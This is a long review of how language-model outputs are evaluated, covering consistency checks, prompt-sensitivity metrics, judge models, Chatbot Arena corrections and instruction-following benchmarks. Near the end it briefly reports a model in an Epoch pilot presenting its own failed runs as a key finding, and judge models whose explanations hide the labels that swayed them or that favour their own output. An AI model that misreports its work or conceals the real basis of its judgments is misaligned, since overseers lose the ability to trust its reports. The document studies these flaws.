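In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues took each wrong answer that a model gave under greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to the same question. If all 16 meant the same, they called it a self-consistent error. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, consistency checks miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

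Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting the inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low AUROC is almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having answers that all meant the same, and correct answers can hardly have lower entropy than that.

Comparing answers from different models is more promising. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The museum could therefore ask a second model the same question and have a person review any disagreement.

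### Checking the measures against people

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 2,976 people to rate on a six-level scale how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Three small open models had written the answers, ten to each of 100 prompts. Half the prompts were questions about a short story, and half came from real conversations with chatbots.

No automatic measure matched the human ratings closely. Across all pairs, Spearman's correlation with the ratings was 0.75 for the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, and 0.74 for BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases. BLEU did surprisingly well, probably because several answers from one model to one prompt tend to reuse the same phrases, so those that differ in wording usually differ in meaning too. It would still rate two answers as similar if they differed only by a "not".

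The measures mostly did worse on the real conversations. For Llama's answers, the embedding model's correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.91 on the story questions to 0.70 on the real conversations. Semantic entropy matched people's ratings less well than the embedding model did, but it was designed to detect errors, and its all-or-nothing clusters fit a six-level scale poorly.

Wu and colleagues didn't test judge models, but other researchers have. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, used GPT-5-mini to decide whether two claims express the same proposition. In a sample of 150 verdicts, a person who couldn't see them agreed with 89.3%. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for claims from a model that often wrote long claims or left out context.

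Grouping several answers at once is harder. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) compared judge models with two experts on 100 lists of five answers, each scored by how the answers grouped by meaning. The models matched the experts' score exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. Weighted kappa, which penalises near misses only slightly, was 0.79. This agreement is good enough for comparing averages, but a third of the individual scores differed from the experts'.

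A judge's mistakes can lean in one direction. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* used a small Qwen3 model as its judge and found that it was usually stricter than a much larger one, rejecting correct answers with less obvious phrasing. In a robustness test, such a judge would make a model look more sensitive to rewording than it is, because reworded prompts tend to produce answers with unusual phrasing.

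Wullschleger and colleagues tested the measures without human raters. They took terms from medical vocabularies that list synonyms, replaced each term with two of its synonyms to simulate two annotators' answers, and then swapped in unrelated concepts for a known share of the pairs. They therefore knew the true agreement between the simulated annotators and compared it with each measure's estimate of Cohen's kappa. To estimate chance agreement for free text, they shuffled one annotator's answers and measured how equivalent the mismatched pairs appeared.

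Embeddings did not reliably distinguish similar but distinct concepts. Judge models were promising but expensive, because estimating chance agreement requires many extra comparisons. Entailment models were a reasonable compromise for short texts but less dependable on long ones.

### One changed detail in a long answer

A long answer can contain twenty correct statements and one wrong one, so a serious change may barely affect a score for the whole text. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a summary in which only a medical condition, a number or a conclusion changes.

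They split the answers to the original and perturbed prompts into segments and match segments with similar meanings, even if the order has changed. Each segment gets a drift score, which is higher the further its meaning is from that of its match. Their training method penalises the average drift and adds an extra penalty for the worst segments. If nine of ten segments have zero drift and the tenth has 0.8, the average is only 0.08, but the maximum is 0.8.

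This is a sensible way to compare answers, but there is little evidence for it. Li and colleagues mostly split the text at punctuation and compare segments by cosine similarity, which could still miss a "not". They also evaluate their trained models with whole-answer measures, which can't show whether the method prevents the local errors it targets. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, their combined risk score was slightly worse than that of an older method, SMART (0.197 against 0.182, where lower is better).

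Farquhar and colleagues instead compare answers about individual facts. They had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each of them three more times. If the new answers disagreed with one another or with the claim, the claim was probably made up. Regenerating the sentence wouldn't have worked, because the new version might cover the person's family instead of their career. The weak step is writing the questions, which sometimes miss the point of the claim.

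The museum could use a simpler version of this. A judge model could list the claims in one answer and check whether the other answer supports, contradicts or omits each one. A contradiction about when it's safe to cross would then count as a failure, no matter how similar the rest of the text was.

### Measuring sensitivity with ProSA and POSIX

ProSA and POSIX both turn differences between answers into a score for prompt sensitivity. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare the grades of answers to every pair of prompts for the same question:

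S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (number of pairs)

Y(p) is the grade of the answer to prompt p. It is either 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or a quality score between 0 and 1. The PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. If a model is right under nine of twelve prompts, 9 × 3 = 27 of the 66 pairs of prompts get different grades, so S is 0.41. For right-or-wrong grades, this is a little over twice the prompt part of the variance in Brittlebench.

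Zhuo and colleagues compare prompts within each question because averages over a dataset can hide changes. Suppose a model gets question A right only under the first template and question B right only under the second. It scores 50% under both templates, so it looks stable, but its PromptSensiScore is 1.

They also measured sensitivity on open-ended requests, using a judge model to score the answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rewording changed an answer's score by about 0.25 on average for each of five models. For comparison, the average difference between answers from Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B was 0.275. Some of that 0.25 may be noise in the judge's scores, because they didn't rerun the unchanged prompts. Sensitivity was among the highest for prompts about scripting and data visualisation, and among the lowest for those about IT problems.

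A model can get a good PromptSensiScore by failing consistently. On the HumanEval coding problems, GPT-4o averaged 79.8% with a score of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B averaged 70.8% with a score of 0.07. Most people would prefer GPT-4o, but Llama scored as more robust, partly because it failed the hard problems under every prompt while GPT-4o solved them under some.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object that grades also miss changes among wrong answers. A model that gives twelve different wrong answers is more sensitive than one that repeats the same wrong answer, but both score zero in ProSA. POSIX therefore ignores correctness and measures how much the probability of an answer changes when another wording replaces the prompt that produced it:

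ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

Here x₁ to x_N are the wordings, yⱼ is the model's answer to xⱼ, and Lⱼ is its length in tokens. Suppose there are two wordings, and the first answer has four tokens, with a log-probability of −2 under its own prompt and −6 under the other. The difference is 4, and dividing it by the four tokens gives a term of 1, so each token is on average about 2.7 times less likely under the other prompt. If the term for the second answer is 0.5, ψ is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions.

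The POSIX index rises when answers are more varied, less similar in meaning or more evenly spread over the alternatives. It also rises when the answer stays the same but the model's confidence in it changes. That second kind of rise might give early warning of a fragile answer, but a user would see no difference. Because POSIX works with exact words, two equivalent answers can produce a high score if each is an unlikely phrasing under the other's prompt.

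POSIX also takes a lot of computation and needs access to probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Chatterjee and colleagues used 21 wordings of each question, which requires 420 cross-comparisons per question.

On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt's template had the largest effect on all eight models, with scores of 0.81 to 1.67, compared with 0.11 to 0.83 for paraphrases. On open-ended questions, paraphrases had the largest effect on six of the eight. All of the models are small and from 2024 or earlier. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut Mistral 7B's template score from 1.22 to 0.20, probably because the example showed what an answer should look like. If so, much of the sensitivity to templates came from uncertainty about the answer's format.

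### Replacing the grader in Flaw or Artifact

In September 2025, Hua and colleagues tested whether prompt sensitivity comes largely from how researchers grade the answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They graded the answers first with conventional methods and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

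On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, since twelve scores with that standard deviation can span at most about 0.025.)

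The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings under different templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional grading, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column looks better partly because it includes stronger models, which are easy to rank above the small ones under any template. On GPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the order of the four open models still changed a lot.

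For these three benchmarks, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The judge instead read an answer that the model had written. Switching to the judge therefore changes both how the answer is obtained and how it is graded, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model write its answer.

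The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show that a grader doesn't have to be a judge model as long as it accepts every correct form of the answer. The conventional grader for MATH was a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equal, so it counts both 0.5 and ½ as correct. Rankings correlated at 0.96 across templates with both this program and the judge model.

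### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for average scores but weaker for individual answers.

To check the judge, they had three students grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed well with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.92 overall, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers about stories are freer and the students agreed less among themselves. The same labels show how often correctness stayed the same under all twelve templates:

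| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues present the 73% as support for their conclusion, but it also means that for more than a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, this was true of nearly half the questions. People graded these answers, so rigid matching can't be the cause. The 73% also includes questions the model got wrong with every template.

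Accuracy can have a very small standard deviation across templates despite such flips. Suppose that 140 questions in a benchmark of 1,000 (14%, as on ARC-Challenge) are decided by independent coin tosses under each template. The number of correct answers would then have a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6, which is 0.006 of the total and about what Gemma 2 showed.

Newer work finds more instability when the question itself changes. Hua and colleagues mostly varied the text around the question, such as the instructions and option labels. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up to their earlier paper on paraphrases, and tested about twenty models on each of six benchmarks. For the median model, the wording decided whether the answer was right on 55% of TruthfulQA questions, 37% of MMLU questions, and 20%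 to 24% of questions on two maths benchmarks and one for tool use. The share was only 6% on SimpleQA, because the models got most of those questions wrong under every wording.

Several judge models graded the TruthfulQA answers, so rigid matching can't explain the 55% either. Some of the smaller figures may partly reflect faulty paraphrases. People disagreed with the automatic check on 2% to 3% of the pairs they reviewed, and one bad variant can affect the result for its whole question, as in IFEval++.

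Faghih and colleagues also compared rewording a prompt with rerunning it under the same settings, which IFEval++ mostly did not do. Four models answered each of seven wordings of every question five times. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Rewording caused more disagreement than rerunning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

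Models with equal average accuracy can also differ in ways that matter to users. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly identical average accuracy over all wordings. But given five random wordings of a question, Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to be right under all five and 9.3 points less likely to be right under at least one. Llama 3 is therefore the better choice for a museum whose visitors each ask once, and Llama 3.1 is better for somebody who can rephrase a question several times and recognise a good answer.

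### When the format is the requirement

The argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* depends on the assumption that an answer's format doesn't affect whether it is right. That is reasonable for a science question, since "B", "Option B" and the text of option B all show that the model knows the answer. The judge is accordingly instructed to ignore any explanation and look only at the final answer.

Five of the twelve multiple-choice templates in the Flaw or Artifact study asked for a particular format, such as "Answer: [choice]". The judge was told to disregard format, so a model that ignored this request and wrote a paragraph ending in the right option still got full marks. The study therefore can't show whether models follow format instructions reliably under different wordings.

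Two answers can mean the same and still deserve different grades when the prompt sets an exact format constraint. In WISE, "Jupiter is the largest planet" meets a five-word limit and "Jupiter is the largest planet here" breaks it, though a judge that compares only meaning would accept both. Replacing the verifier with a lenient judge would make the model look more robust without making its output more usable.

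A rigid grader is unfair only when it enforces a format that the prompt never requested. A template that ends with "Response:" gives the model no reason to write a bare letter, so the tester is wrong to fail it for writing a sentence. If the template does ask for a bare letter, a model that writes a sentence has failed to follow the instruction. A tester can distinguish these two kinds of error by running a verifier on the unedited answer and a judge model on its meaning, then reporting both results for every wording of the prompt.

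## Human preferences and judge models on MT-Bench

Many requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no reference answer, and no program can tell which of two attempts is better. Testers therefore often ask people which one they prefer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, built two tests around such preferences and checked whether GPT-4 could judge in place of people. Much later use of judge models stems from their results.

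### Experts, crowds and GPT-4

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, role-play, maths and coding. Each question has two turns, and the second sometimes adds a constraint. One question first asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered all the questions. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and either picked the better one or called a tie, giving about 3,000 votes.

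Chatbot Arena gets its votes from the public. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

GPT-4 also judged the MT-Bench pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, Zheng and colleagues counted the result as a tie. The table shows the percentage of the time that two graders agreed about first-turn answers.

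| Graders | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63 | 81 |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66 | 85 |
| Two graders choosing at random | 33 | 50 |

The paper's headline result, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, comes from the last column, which leaves out ties. This removed about a third of the comparisons, the ones graders agreed on least. The vote counts imply that when at least one of two people called a tie, both did only about 27% of the time.

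Agreement between GPT-4 and people also rose with the gap between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model should therefore expect agreement closer to 70%.

GPT-4 was a poor judge of maths, even on problems it could solve, apparently because the answers it was grading misled it. In a small test, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the number to 6, and giving it a solution it had written separately reduced it to 3.

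### What a vote says about instructions

A preference vote is a single verdict on everything about an answer. In describing its research, Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, lists tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance among the components of a preference. Instruction-following also affects the vote, but the vote doesn't show how much.

Suppose the system prompt for the museum's guide limits answers to three bullets, and the guide gives a visitor two answers about the tides, one with three dull bullets and the other with four lively ones. The visitor can't see the limit and will probably vote for the second answer. Even a person who had set the limit might forgive the extra bullet.

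The first example in Zheng and colleagues' paper has the same problem. The user asks a multiple-choice question about central banks and adds "Output the answer only." Vicuna-13B gives just the option, while LLaMA-13B writes a full sentence. After a follow-up question, GPT-4 prefers Vicuna because LLaMA's later answer is repetitive, and its explanation doesn't mention the earlier format. This omission is consistent with the judge's instructions to focus on the second question, but the verdict doesn't show whether either model met the constraint.

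Votes can identify poor replies that verifiers accept. The reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4." satisfied IFBench's verifier by listing five numbers, but it would lose almost any vote against a real explanation.

A model can score much higher on MT-Bench without learning many new facts. Training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its score, which GPT-4 gives on a scale of 1 to 10, from 2.74 to 5.95. Its accuracy on MMLU only rose from 35.2% to 37.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly. Some of the gain must come from more than style, though, because the original LLaMA wasn't trained to hold a conversation.

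### Testing judges for bias

Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude v1 for 23.8%. Claude picked whichever answer came first for 75% of the pairs. That figure fell to 11.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so much of the bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

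Newer judge models still have trouble with close pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judge models compare all 15 pairs per question in both orders. When all six answers came from the same model, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the pairs. People were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in the hard cases. An inconsistent verdict may therefore mean only that the two answers are similar in quality, which is a good reason to count it as a tie. Having the judge write its own rubric first reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, while more reasoning helped only slightly.

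Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that aren't better. A common test correlates the difference in length with the verdict, but this can't separate bias from quality, since the longer answer may be better. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by adding length without adding content. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 put a reworded copy of the list above the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

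Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. Measuring it requires a human baseline, because a strong model's answers may win on merit. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But GPT-4 and Claude v1 also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to determine whether self-preference was real. A controlled test is difficult because it requires rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

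Anyone who knows what a judge likes can tailor answers to it, so scores from a judge can rise without the answers getting better.

### Correcting for length and style

AlpacaEval has a judge model compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the model wins. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) calls the method used in its length-controlled version regression-based debiasing. A regression predicts the judge's verdict from the two models, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in answer length. AlpacaEval then recalculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

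For example, suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with a baseline, and its answers are always longer by an amount that adds 0.5 to its log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Subtracting the 0.5 due to length leaves −0.09, a win rate of about 48%, so the model would fall just behind the baseline.

The Arena uses a similar correction for people's votes, called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the Arena, published that August. The Arena's scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. Style control adds one more term:

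P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. Length, headers, bold text and lists each have their own z and γ. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

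When these terms were included, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational, so it can penalise a model whose answers are longer because they are more thorough.

Both corrections are also a problem for evaluating instruction-following, because users often ask for a particular length or layout. Style control estimates one average effect of lists across all prompts and applies it whether the user requested a list, banned lists or didn't mention them. This makes the overall ranking fairer but can't identify which model wrote three bullets because the user asked for them.

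### The Arena in 2026

By May 2026, Arena had more than 5 million votes. It has separate leaderboards for text, code, search, documents, images, video and agents. Style control seems to have become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, judging by an entry from that month in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* that makes an exception for search, where style affects votes differently.

Human voters also have biases. In March 2026, Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for style.

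More votes can't fix unequal access to Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores, and argues that companies with more Arena data can overfit their models to it. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has labeled the model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, includes a measure called steerability, which is closer to instruction-following than a preference vote is. It originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, which gave no credit to models that didn't need correcting. Since September it has covered every reply that Arena can judge, so a model benefits from getting things right the first time.

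### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest recent test of judge models, reported in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers. The judges compared answers from three benchmarks: MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, where people had already chosen one answer over another.

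The table shows some of the results, all for MT-Bench except the JudgeBench kappa column. "Exact match" is the share of verdicts that agree with the human label. "Flip rate" is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the verdict. "Repeatability" measures how consistent the judge's verdicts are across repeated runs, with a maximum of 1.

| Judge | Exact match | Kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias | Flip rate | Repeatability |
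|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.932 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.988 |
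| Qwen3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.992 |

On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

### Most of the gap comes from ties

Their explanation is that exact match gives credit for chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), so they put chance agreement at about 1/3 and say that an exact match of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But for an exact match of 0.85, the formula for kappa gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be about 71% for kappa to be 0.48.

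The two numbers probably differ because they cover different comparisons. Exact match excludes every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't explicitly state whether kappa includes these pairs, but a chance level of 1/3 makes sense only if it does. With that chance level, a kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of about 65% (0.48 × 0.67 + 0.33). On the non-tied pairs alone, where chance agreement is about 50%, an exact match of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.70. The correction for chance therefore accounts for roughly 15 points of the gap between 0.85 and 0.48, and the ties account for the other 22.

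An agreement of 65% is slightly higher than the 63% that Zheng and colleagues found between two people. By the same calculation, those two people have a kappa of about 0.44, lower than that of several judges in the audit. The modest kappas on MT-Bench are therefore probably due more to people disagreeing about these answers, especially about ties, than to any weakness in the judges.

This would also explain why MT-Bench barely separates the judges. All 21 kappas are between 0.376 and 0.511, whereas on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The paper's text and ranking table give this drop as 15 places, but the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. The 14 may be left over from an earlier version, since one passage also refers to 20 judges instead of 21. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average,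 so the exact number of places matters little. Llama's low score on JudgeBench matters more, because it shows that a judge can match people's preferences about as well as the best models do and still be bad at telling which answer is correct.

### Repeatable but biased

Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in position A, with each pair shown in both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B was also the most repeatable judge, at 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 with a bias of 0.125. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless for comparing answers.

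The bias figures can hide how much order affects a judge, because preferences for different positions on different questions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 has a bias of only 0.020 but changes its verdict on 18.1% of pairs when their order changes, so the flip rate is the safer number to check. The largest bias figures also don't fit the definition. If a judge flips on 18.9% of pairs, always in favour of the same position, that position wins about 59.5% of the time, which makes the bias 0.095. The published figure for Qwen is twice that, possibly because it measures the gap between the two positions' win rates or because ties affected the count.

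Verbosity bias, measured as the correlation between length difference and verdict, was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often somewhat better or somewhat worse, so even an unbiased judge would normally show some correlation. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02. The result is encouraging, but a padding test like Zheng and colleagues' would be more convincing. Norman and colleagues limit the finding to their single set of judging instructions. They also turned off or minimised reasoning where they could, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

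They recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with stored answers turned off, and measure how well it agrees with itself.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
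5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These are sensible, and most need few resources. The first check should also include the rule for handling ties and the agreement between two people on the same comparisons, because a kappa of 0.48 is easy to misread without them.

Unell and colleagues' method, Metric Match, reduces the number of human labels needed to compare a judge with people. It draws 20 random subsets of the answers and calculates how well the judge agrees with other models on each. It then picks the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set, and people label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy. It relies on other models' scores to find subsets that are also typical of human scores, so it is riskier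 for tasks where models and people disagree in unusual ways.

### Reasons that judges don't give

Judge models usually explain their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading these explanations can reveal bias. They gave six older judge models pairs of answers with invented labels, such as "new (2025)" on one and "old (1950)" on the other, then swapped the labels. In 100 pairs the answers were explanations written for a general audience, and in another 100 they were creative texts.

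With the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled "new" than when it was labelled "old". None of its explanations mentioned the date. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points on the factual set and 16 on the creative texts, again without any mention of the date. Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations on the factual set, but its verdicts still shifted by 32 points. The judges also tended to prefer answers labelled as written by an expert or an educated author.

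Some of the shift on factual questions is defensible, because an explanation of genetics from 1950 could well be out of date. That reason doesn't apply to fiction, where Haiku's shift was largest. Some of the other effects were small. For example, GPT-4o preferred factual answers labelled as human over those labelled as a model's by 6 points, which could be chance with only 100 pairs.

A tester should remove names, dates and other labels before the judge receives the answers, and look for bias by changing one thing at a time. The judge's explanations may not reveal the bias, because a judge that favours long answers may well describe them as "more detailed".

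### Grading real work by hand

Benchmarks and preference votes can both miss differences that matter at work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a comparison of six models on tasks from its own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models score about the same on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

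*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round in October, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. This is again the difference between constraint-level and task-level pass rates, since the models met most items but passed no task.

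The missed items could be the most important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge model reading only the final write-up could easily have accepted that finding, but a researcher who checked the setup would not have.

The 17-point gap calls for some caution. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. If November's round was about the same size, a complete failure on one task could lower a model's average by 7 points or more. The tasks also reflect one organisation's work and taste. But replacing Epoch's graders with the models wouldn't have been a safe way to test more tasks, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

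## Testing the judges in IF-RewardBench

A judge model can predict people's preferences well and still be bad at noticing broken constraints. When one answer is better in every way, a judge that rewards only polish will agree with most voters. Agreement with votes on MT-Bench therefore gives little indication of how the judge will choose when the more polished answer breaks a constraint, such as by exceeding a bullet limit by one.

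### Polished answers that disobey

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a test called LLMBar for this problem. It has 419 pairs of answers, and in each pair only one answer follows the instruction. They adapted 100 pairs from existing preference data. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the answer that doesn't follow the instruction often looks better.

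To make many of the adversarial pairs, they took an instruction and found a similar one that asks for something else. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. For example, if the original instruction was to explain tides to a child, the second answer might be polished but explain waves. They then threw out pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs.

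With a basic prompt, GPT-4 picked the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. A reward model trained on human preferences scored 70.0% on the ordinary pairs and 38.0% on the adversarial ones, which is worse than chance. Adding general rules to GPT-4's prompt, such as prioritizing honest execution of the instruction, raised its adversarial score to 80.8%. On older sets of human preferences, including MT-Bench, the choice of judge or prompt made little difference.

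Newer judges do much better on LLMBar. In tests reported in *IF-RewardBench*, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, both scored 88.1% on the adversarial pairs. But a judge that catches a big mistake, such as answering the wrong question, may still miss a small one, such as an extra bullet point.

### How people labelled the answers

IF-RewardBench, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests judges on smaller differences. It has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of these, 393 are single requests, 202 are conversations with several turns, and 247 involve a system prompt. Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 answers. All the answers to any one instruction come from the same model, so a judge can't do well just by recognising a stronger model's style.

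A language model split most of the instructions into checklists of constraints, and people corrected the checklists. If an instruction came with a program for checking its constraints, the researchers used that. For the rest, they trained 22 college students, who had to pass an exam first. Two of them independently marked each constraint as met or broken, and any omission or error counted as broken. An inspector then reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other answers. The dataset cost about $15,000, or $18 per final instruction.

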